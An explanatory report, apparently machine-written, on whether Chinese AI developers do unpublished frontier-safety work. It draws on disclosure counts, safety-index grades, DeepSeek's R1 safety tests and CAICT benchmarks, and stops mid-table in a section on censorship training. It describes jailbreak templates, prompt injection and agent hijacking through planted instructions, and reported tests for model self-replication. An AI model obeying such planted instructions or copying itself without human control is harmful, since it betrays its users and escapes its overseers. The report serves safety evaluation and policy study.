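# Why Chinese AI companies might keep safety work private, and whether hidden work is plausible

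## What does it mean to say that Chinese safety work goes unseen?

Chinese companies build some of the world's most widely used AI models but publish little about how safe those models are. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found a published safety result for only 3.6% of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). This count covers only published results, and the companies may have run tests that nobody outside has seen.

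The invisible-work hypothesis is that Chinese AI companies do substantially more frontier-safety work than outsiders can see. Frontier-safety work means testing for, researching or guarding against severe harm from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical misuse, and loss of human control.

The hypothesis has a weak form, that some unpublished testing exists, and a strong form, that there is enough unpublished work to close much of the gap with Western companies. One credible case is enough for the weak form, and there is already a report of one. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, the start-up DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks and does not publish the results. Supporting the strong form would take evidence of safety teams of some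 size, computing time reserved for tests, evaluations before each major release and, ideally, a release that a company delayed or changed because of what its testers found.

The published Western safety work that Chinese companies are compared with is uneven. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks, which are written policies on which risks a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised some of the Western work, including Anthropic's tests of whether its models could carry out AI research on their own or scheme. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. Western companies presumably hold some results back too, so hidden Chinese work narrows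 the gap between the two sides only to the extent that it exceeds hidden Western work.

Another explanation for the silence is that Chinese companies have no safety work to publish. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this view, saying that Chinese companies neither test for dangerous capabilities before they deploy new frontier models nor follow published safety policies. The lack of publications is equally consistent with hidden work and with no work. Direct evidence of unpublished work could distinguish the two, as could a good explanation of why a company would keep such work private.

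### The nine companies

The nine developers in the SemiAnalysis count are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. The first four are large internet companies. Before they built AI models, Alibaba made its money from online shopping, ByteDance from TikTok, Tencent from messaging and games, and Baidu from search. The other five are start-ups. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot got part of its funding from Alibaba and Tencent.

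*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a whole family of models, while the smaller DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have less computing power and concentrate on one flagship. Safety tests also need computing power, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, lists safety evaluation among the uses for which Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. Two of the start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, have become easier to observe because they made disclosures for their stock market listings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*, a newsletter from a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, describes these disclosures as a new source of information on how the two companies talk about safety.

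Several of the nine release their best models as open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's output. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as recent examples. This has given Chinese developers a wide reach. Between August 2024 and August 2025, their models accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, compared with 15.8% for American developers, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

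Testing before release matters more when a model's weights are open. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall such a model, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards by training it further or by writing prompts that trick it. Open weights also limit what can stay hidden, because anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3 and measure how it behaves. But an outsider cannot tell from the weights whether Moonshot ran the same measurements before release, or what it did about the results.

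### One word for safety and security

Much of the confusion about Chinese safety work comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft Chinese standard for chatbots and similar services. The Chinese draft came with its own English title, which used "security". In a note to CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the translator explains that the English text nevertheless uses "safety" in most places. CSET then used "safety" in the title of its translation of the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

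English-language news has the same ambiguity. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese authorities had begun to build a "safety benchmark" for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, among the concerns the benchmark was meant to address. These are real problems, but they are not frontier risks.

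Analysts disagree about how ambiguous "AI safety" is when Chinese companies use it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a set of "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments" in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and information control, objected in 2025 that ten of the signatories had also contributed to official standards in which "AI safety" puts political security first. The overlap is good evidence that these companies use the term for political content, but they may use it for other things too. The pledge alone is not enough to establish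 which kind of safety their engineers spend their time on.

### Three kinds of work

Content security means keeping a model's output within Chinese political, legal and social rules, including censorship rules. The main document is a national standard that CSET translated. CSET counted more than 30 named risks in an earlier version. Some are familiar everywhere, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, and others are specific to China, such as how a model should answer questions about the country's political system and history. Under the current version, according to Colville, a developer filters its training data, then keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. Violations of "core socialist values" come first in the list of risks. This work is laborious and continuous, and a company has to do it to launch a public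 service legally.

Safeguards against misuse are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. A developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, tries to break these defences before attackers do, and bans abusive accounts. Some of this work concerns fraud or harassment. It counts as frontier-safety work when the harm would be severe, as with requests for help making a nerve agent or attacking a power grid.

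Frontier-risk evaluation and alignment research deal with the model itself. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model, if nothing held it back, could do or assist something severely harmful, such as breaking into a well-defended network or guiding an amateur through producing a pathogen. Alignment research examines whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, and whether they would notice if it deceived them.

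The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy that tests Chinese models, draws similar divisions in its own benchmark, released in February 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the benchmark has separate headings for content safety, adversarial safety (resistance to prompts designed to break a model's defences) and frontier safety, which covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains.

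The separation matters for the invisible-work hypothesis because content security does not count towards it. A company could employ hundreds of people on its question bank and still not know whether its model can help make a weapon.

### What a company can publish

A research paper reports a method or a finding, which may have nothing to do with a product. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, but 20 of the 28 key research groups it identified are at universities. The total is therefore weak evidence of what the nine companies do with their own models.

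A model-specific safety result is a published finding about the safety of one named model. DeepSeek published an example for R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues note that a later, peer-reviewed report on R1 included twelve pages on safety. A company's statement in a launch announcement that it tested its model thoroughly does not count, because readers don't learn what the testers found.

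A safety framework is a commitment a company makes in advance. At least twelve companies worldwide had published or announced one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. Two Chinese documents have similar names but are not company commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt. The AI Safety Governance Framework is official guidance from a standards committee.

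An invented company shows how the safety work a firm does can differ from what it publishes. Lanting, a start-up with 400 staff, is about to release an open-weight coding model. Twelve people maintain its bank of test questions, replace some of the questions every month, and retrain the model whenever it gives a forbidden answer on politics. Two others have written a paper with a university on how to catch deception in small models, but they didn't study any of Lanting's own models. In the last week before the launch, one engineer tests whether the new model can find and exploit flaws in common server software, finds that it sometimes can, and reports this to the chief executive in a slide deck. Lanting then publishes a forty-page technical report full of coding scores.

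An outsider who counts publications will find that Lanting has one research paper, no model-specific safety result and no safety framework. Lanting's staff could truthfully say that they work on *anquan* every day. The engineer's week makes the weak form of the hypothesis true of Lanting, but it falls far short of the strong form. The published record would look the same if the engineer had twenty colleagues and three months before every launch.

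### The state bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and generative AI services, and companies must register public chatbots with it before launch. The CAC is a Communist Party body, and its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. It supervises TC260, the committee that writes China's security standards for generative AI. TC260's remit is wider than censorship. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In March 2026, the committee also set up a working group on AI safety, led by the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

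The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry and the reporting of software vulnerabilities. SCSP places MIIT among the parts of government that push for rapid adoption of AI. CAICT, which belongs to the ministry, has tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu but has reported most of its results without naming the model, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

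The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service, responsible for espionage abroad and political security at home. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risk that set out six categories of danger. The first was the danger to political security from hostile forces that use synthetic video and automated accounts to stir up unrest.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that no body in the Chinese system both specialises in evaluating frontier risk and has authority across the relevant fields. Officials with power over a company's launch examine its content-security work, but no examiner of comparable power reviews its frontier-safety work. Frontier-safety work is therefore likely to leave fewer traces in official procedure, however much of it there is.

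### Four proposed reasons for silence

If companies do such work, something must keep them from publishing it. There are four main candidates:

- Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests and teaching it to avoid forbidden political subjects may involve the same data, staff and tests, so a company that published its safety work might expose its censorship training.
- Confidentiality rules, whether they protect state secrets, regulatory files or unrepaired software flaws, might bar a company from releasing what it found.
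- A company that announced a dangerous capability in its own model might bring down restrictions from Beijing, Washington or both.
- Publication might hand competitors useful methods and an unflattering score to quote, while a company that said nothing would give them neither.

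## How much safety work do Chinese AI companies publish?

The 3.6% figure comes from *Beijing will not pace the frontier*, a review SemiAnalysis released in October 2026. It covers models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. A result counted if it was public and belonged to one identifiable version of a model. SemiAnalysis accepted results on harmful answers, refusals, privacy, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round a model's restrictions, according to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab. This definition is broad enough that it would include a table of how often a chatbot refuses to write insults.

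The 857 releases divide as follows:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

China Economic Review reports that only nine of the 31 results were available when the model launched. Another 16 came out afterwards, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The published breakdown gives no timing for the other six. A company that publishes late may still have tested before launch and needed the time to write up its results. But thousands of people can download an open-weight model in six weeks, and the developer can't recall those copies.

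Antipov reports that four of the nine launch-day documents describe how the model behaves and three cover its capacity for cyberattacks or biological harm, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 coming closest to a proper assessment. So for about one release in 285, a reader could learn on launch day whether the developer had found that kind of danger.

SemiAnalysis also looked separately at reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer and are currently improving fastest. It found no published results for 93% of them. This is only slightly better than the figure for the whole sample, so the age of some models does little to explain why so few results are published.

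A percentage for each company would be much harder to interpret. The nine companies average about 95 releases each, far more than the number of flagship models any of them has had, and developers often release one model in several sizes and in versions for chat, coding or smaller computers. Suppose one company publishes a thorough safety report on the largest of ten variants, while a rival with a single model publishes one refusal rate. The first company scores 10% and the second 100%, although the first has told the public far more. Ranking companies this way would disadvantage Alibaba, which has a whole family of models, and favour start-ups that concentrate on one flagship.

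The review measures disclosure, so it can't detect private tests like the ones DeepSeek reportedly runs. It also misses some tests by outsiders. In July 2025 CAICT evaluated 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk, according to ChinAI. But most of CAICT's published results don't name the model, so the review can't count them as results for any release.

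### What companies report about their flagships

Comparing one flagship model per company avoids the problem with variants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does this for nine companies, three of them Chinese, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It records which tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks each company had described.

For DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, they found no mention of either kind of test. For Zhipu's GLM-5, they recorded that the company had released the same version that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but found no details of biological or chemical tests. That entry implies that Zhipu ran a final round of some kind, but it doesn't show what the round covered or what Zhipu learned from it.

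The leading American companies published much more about their models from the same period. Anthropic described how nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Claude Opus 4.7 for help with weapons. It concluded that the model needed strong safeguards but fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers to questions about laboratory work with those of people with doctorates, and had the model attack 15 simulated computer networks. Meta reported that its model Muse Spark, without safeguards, reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

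These reports are useful because they connect a measurement to a decision. Readers can see what the company tested, which version it tested, where it had set the threshold and what it did about the result, and they can disagree. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had nearly exhausted one common type of hacking test, which makes a high score on it less informative.

Chinese companies publish detailed technical reports, and these sometimes contain part of what a safety report would need. Zhipu's report on GLM-5, for example, gives the model's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether an AI system can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Future of Life Institute noted that this score was unrelated to risk assessment. Anthropic, by contrast, ran CyberGym on Claude Opus 4.7 as one of several tests in an assessment of cyber risk,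 and compared the result with those of its earlier models.

Zhipu reported how good GLM-5 is at finding flaws, but not whether the company had considered what an attacker could do with that skill or what score would have led it to hold the model back. A lack of tools doesn't explain why Zhipu hasn't published a basic cyber evaluation, because it had already run a suitable test and published the score. It would still have had to test more difficult attacks, set a threshold and explain its decision, which is the more demanding part of the work.

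### How the Safety Index grades silence

The Future of Life Institute gave its evidence to a panel of seven experts, who graded the companies in six areas. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and the overall score is the average across areas. The table shows the overall score and four of the six grades.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
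|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies do worst in risk assessment, where the grade depends on what a company has published about its own tests. Zhipu and Alibaba do much better in current harms, where they rank above Meta and xAI. The panel based that grade largely on benchmarks that outsiders can run without the company's help, but also considered privacy, incidents and military use, among other things. The difference is to some degree a sign of unseen safety work, because a model doesn't learn to refuse harmful requests unless somebody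 trains it to. But these benchmarks mostly measure ordinary good behaviour, and a model can do well on them even if its developer has never checked whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

An F in risk assessment means the panel had almost nothing to assess. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. Reviewers also treated missing information differently when they graded governance. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

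In April 2026 the institute gave the companies a chance to fill the gaps by emailing them a survey of 35 questions on topics such as external testing, safety teams and the use of models inside the company. Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. A company with a large hidden safety programme could have described it in general terms without publishing test results, so the missing replies are some evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. The evidence is weak, since a company may ignore a foreign advocacy group's questionnaire for many reasons. Zhipu also got no obvious benefit from answering, as it finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba.

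The index contains some evidence of internal safety work. Reviewers slightly raised the safety-framework grades of Zhipu and Alibaba because both have dedicated safety teams. At Alibaba, the team that builds the Qwen models and the company's security team share this work. The reviewers also credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Neither point shows how many people work on severe risks, as opposed to content security.

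### What the companies promised

Some of these companies had promised to publish more. Zhipu and Mistral were among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, except where this would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree.

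This exception lets a signatory keep some test results private, for reasons similar to those that might explain Chinese companies' silence. It is a weak excuse for publishing no framework at all, because a company can state its thresholds and procedures without revealing test results. Sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Zhipu or Mistral.

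DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the international pledges in Seoul, but they joined the Chinese commitments of December 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as similar. A year and a half later, neither company had published a framework. The panel gave some credit for the signatures, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". DeepSeek has since published a risk management policy, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The policy appeared about two years after DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments.

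The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they take their lead from the state. American companies write their own policies, while Chinese companies may follow official guidance or even draft standards that don't yet have legal force. This could explain why a Chinese company sees little point in writing its own framework. It explains the missing test results less well, because the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, so a company could meet every requirement without running any frontier tests.

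### Where Western companies fall short

A fair comparison would apply the SemiAnalysis count to Western companies too, including every small variant that Google or Meta has released since 2021. Western companies would certainly look worse by that count than by their flagship reports. Even among flagships, the clearest divide in the Safety Index is between four American companies and everyone else. The French company Mistral had published no framework and no biological or cyber tests for its flagship, and it scored lower overall than DeepSeek. xAI had published some test scores for Grok 4.1, but not which risk level the model had reached or any data on whether it could carry out AI research.

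Some of the better record is now also required by law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Other commitments are voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. A published framework shows what a company intends at the time, but the company can change it later.

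Even the four leaders leave important things out. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it examined. These are controlled experiments that measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, which they test more directly than a virology quiz does. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use outside testers but pay some of them, and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish.

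Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and the public learns very little about the risks during that period. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal use. It said the external testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

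## What is known of safety work that was done but not published?

### DeepSeek's private evaluation

In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its own models for frontier risks and kept the results private. This is the most specific public report of hidden frontier testing at a Chinese company. DeepSeek did not comment on the report, according to Chang and Hsiao's article in the trade publication DIGITIMES, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*.

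CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Quietly Tests Safeguards Against AI Self-Replication* attributes its story to one person familiar with the matter, who said that DeepSeek had tested for self-replication, where a model copies itself to other machines without human help, and for offensive cyber capabilities. Both are frontier risks.

The source did not disclose what DeepSeek found, when it ran the tests or which models it used. We also don't know how many people worked on the evaluation or for how long, how hard they tried to bring out the models' full abilities, or whether the company changed anything afterwards.

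The second-hand accounts also differ in important ways. Chang and Hsiao mention "unnamed sources" in the plural and describe the evaluation as covering risks to public safety and social stability. Chinese officials often use "social stability" when discussing content control, so on that description alone the work might have been content security. The detail about self-replication makes this less likely.

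In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed recent versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and warned specifically about self-replication, which gave DeepSeek a good reason to look into that risk. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it ran its own tests before or after the warning.

The report relies on a single anonymous source, who may have wanted DeepSeek to look responsible, so it can't strongly support any claim. I still think it makes the weak form of the invisible-work hypothesis more likely than not for DeepSeek.

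 It carries almost no weight for the strong form, because it contains nothing about the scale of the work.

### The safety tests in DeepSeek's Nature paper

Nature published DeepSeek-AI's peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. The paper's supplement contains the safety report, which describes four sets of tests and a filter that DeepSeek runs around the model.

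After each exchange, the filter compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with eleven rules. V3 identifies any rule the answer breaks, and the system then decides whether to withdraw the answer. One rule forbids advice on hacking or on making weapons or controlled biochemicals. Another requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", and a third forbids teaching people how to bypass network restrictions. DeepSeek therefore uses the same prompt to screen for dangerous misuse and for content security.

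This filter protects only people who use DeepSeek's own service. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without it, so DeepSeek reported many of its results both with and without the filter.

For the first set of tests, DeepSeek used six public benchmarks covering subjects such as violence, fraud, self-harm and social bias. It ran two of them itself and copied the other scores from HELM, an independent leaderboard. It also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, made up of 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 subjects and their English translations. DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were safe, and found that its ratings matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time in a sample. DeepSeek then translated questions from this test into 50 languages. It also combined its questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its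 restrictions.

| Test | R1 alone | R1 with filter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, one of the public benchmarks (safety score) | 35.0% | 89.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek's own questions (unsafe answers) | 25.2% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Questions in 50 languages (safety score) | 74.2% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Questions with jailbreaks (unsafe answers) | 85.9% | 4.3% | 26.2% |

Claude's scores include any filters that Anthropic runs, so the fairest comparison is with the filtered version of R1. DeepSeek attributed R1's low score on HarmBench to questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics.

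Copyright can't explain the jailbreak result. Without the filter, R1 gave an unsafe answer about six times out of seven, and anyone could download this unfiltered version. The filter cut unsafe answers to 4.3%, but mostly through refusals, which made up 87.3% of the responses. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering result for the unfiltered model. But people had been downloading R1 for eight months by the time that result appeared in Nature, which illustrates what can be missing from the public record.

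Almost all of this is content or misuse testing. The 28 subjects include gambling, religious discrimination, family ethics and threats to national security. Cybercrime is another, with 40 of the 1,120 questions. Those questions test whether R1 will answer, so a model can fail by giving advice that would be useless to a real attacker. DeepSeek reported no tests of how much R1 could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, or of whether it could copy itself or deceive its developers.

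The tools for a broader assessment existed in China at the time. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven risk areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, autonomous AI research and strategic deception. If DeepSeek had already finished its private evaluation when it wrote the supplement, it left the results out of the document where they would have fitted best. It may equally have run those tests later.

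In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a critic on Springer Nature's community site called the safety evaluation very thorough but objected that all of the tests were static. This criticism is fair even of the jailbreak test, because DeepSeek used a fixed collection of templates, whereas a determined attacker changes tactics after each failure.

### Did peer review prompt the disclosure?

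DeepSeek added details about R1's training data and safety in response to peer reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, argued that it becomes very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks if companies don't publicly share most of the process behind them.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek already had the results or ran new tests for the reviewers. In the supplement, DeepSeek compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and uses leaderboard scores copied that April. At least these comparisons were therefore made after R1's release. The questions may be older, because DeepSeek describes them as an internal set for monitoring its model's safety.

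The supplement is good evidence that DeepSeek had people who could build and run a large safety test, but much weaker evidence that they did so before the company released R1.

### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT, the state academy that tests Chinese models, holds results that are only partly public. It runs its AI Safety Benchmark with an industry alliance that helps it recruit companies. According to ChinAI, CAICT invited companies to register their models for the 2026 round, scheduled the tests for June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise results afterwards.

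The benchmark is large. CAICT's research report on AI safety governance (2026) puts it at more than a million test items and over 20 methods of attack, developed with more than 30 organisations. The subjects have varied from round to round:

- In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which also handle images, against attacks such as prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into the material a model reads. It did not publicly attribute the scores to companies, as ChinAI's *Abandoned?* notes.
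- The results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination. In the hallucination results that CAICT later included in its governance report, all fifteen models had a rate above 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.
- In July 2025 CAICT published its ratings of the 15 models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Besides the nine medium-risk models, it rated one as controllable, three as low risk and two as high risk.

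The July round covered coding models. CAICT's test set for such models has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. CAICT staff took code from real open-source projects and used 13 attack methods to turn it into malicious requests. The set tests safeguards against misuse, which is a topic closer to frontier safety than hallucination is. But it doesn't measure how much damage a skilled attacker could do with a model.

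CAICT's first round, in April 2024, included categories called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". These sound more like frontier safety, but none of the 2025 results described here comes from tests of that kind.

CAICT's anonymous reporting leaves out information that users would want. CAICT reported that the rate at which one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content rose by 200%, or tripled, when testers tried to induce it. CAICT knows which model this was, and the developer may too, but a business choosing between Chinese reasoning models does not.

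CAICT has named the model it tested in at least one case. With the financial technology company Ant Group, it tested DeepSeek's R1 and reported that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. It called this a new type of content security risk.

CAICT's report doesn't explain why most results are anonymous. The most likely reason is that CAICT depends on companies to volunteer. Companies can advertise a certificate, but they would have a reason not to volunteer again if CAICT published their failures. CAICT's parent ministry, MIIT, also has little to gain from embarrassing companies whose products it wants businesses to adopt.

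These evaluations are the strongest proof that there can be safety results that the public can't match to a company. They are less informative about the companies' own safety work, because CAICT did the testing. CAICT may not even have needed the companies' help in July 2025, since all three release open-weight models.

### Amount, depth and effect on releases

Some unpublished work clearly exists, at least in the broad sense of safety testing, but its extent is much harder to establish. The most extensive evidence comes from the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024, which 22 companies had signed by the time of CAICT's report. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 examples of their safety practices, such as how they organise their safety teams, test models by attacking them and respond to emergencies. Most of these companies therefore probably have some safety staff and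 procedures, but the examples don't show how many people work on severe risks or what they have found.

CAICT also says that in large companies, AI safety usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the technical, legal and research teams it needs. It complains, too, that data on vulnerabilities, past cases and defensive techniques is scattered among companies, with no platform for sharing it. So the companies have knowledge that outsiders can't see, although much of it is probably about ordinary software security.

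The report's examples give some indication of how deep the companies' safety work goes. It cites Alibaba for its rules on personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. For thresholds for severe risks, it cites OpenAI, and for tests of deception and hidden capabilities, it cites Anthropic, Apollo Research and other Western groups. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all assisted with the report. If any of them had a substantial frontier-safety programme, it could easily have come up during that work, and the report was an obvious place to mention it. The companies may have asked for it to be left out, so its absence is only moderate evidence against the strong form.

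Tests of released models provide another indirect check. In September 2025 the American standards agency NIST found that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to agent hijacking than leading American models. In these attacks, someone plants instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. Any private work DeepSeek had done on this defence had not brought it up to the American level. But a company could neglect hijacking and still test carefully for biological risks, so the finding doesn't rule out hidden work of other kinds.

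There is even less evidence that unpublished tests changed a release. Nothing in DeepSeek's supplement suggests that its safety tests delayed R1 or changed the released weights, and outsiders don't know which models the private evaluation covered. The clearest case of a delay is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The case shows that safety concerns can delay a Chinese release, but it isn't an example of secret work because Zhipu announced the delay publicly.

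More unpublished records of this kind may soon exist. Under the policy DeepSeek published in December 2026, the company can release the weights of its most capable models only after it has recorded internally that the remaining risk is safely below its red lines (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

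## Does censorship training make safety work too sensitive to publish?

A company might keep records of its safety work private to avoid exposing its censorship training. Engineers use much the same methods to teach a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes and questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

### How a company makes a model comply

The current rules are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it.

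An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as promoting terrorism and pornography. The other 23 are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, seven violations of other people's rights such as defamation, and two kinds of unreliable answer, which count as risks in services like medical advice. The appendix doesn't explicitly list cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.

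The work starts with the training data. Before collecting text from a source, the company checks a sample, and it must leave the source out if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. That term covers every risk on the list except the two kinds of unreliable answer. The company samples the text again after collecting it, then filters all the data with keywords, human spot checks and classifiers (models that sort text into categories).

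Filtering can't remove all forbidden content. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that the amount of data makes this practically impossible, and that a model can also make up forbidden content. So the company then uses alignment training to shape how the model answers. Annotators label examples of good and bad answers, and engineers train the model further on them. A second person must check every safety example, but only a sample from each batch of ordinary examples. The standard recommends that the annotators' instructions cover all 31 risks, so the same people may label examples of separatism and of age discrimination. It also recommends storing the safety examples apart from other data.

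An aligned model still makes mistakes, so companies add filters to catch them. Ablove and colleagues studied the filters of five Chinese chatbots in March 2025 by intercepting the traffic between the servers and their own browser. They found a service could block a question as soon as it arrived, after a web search, or while the answer was appearing. When they asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, and the website then replaced it with a content warning.

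The standard sets these minimums for the company's own checks:

| What the company prepares or checks | Minimum size | Updates | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
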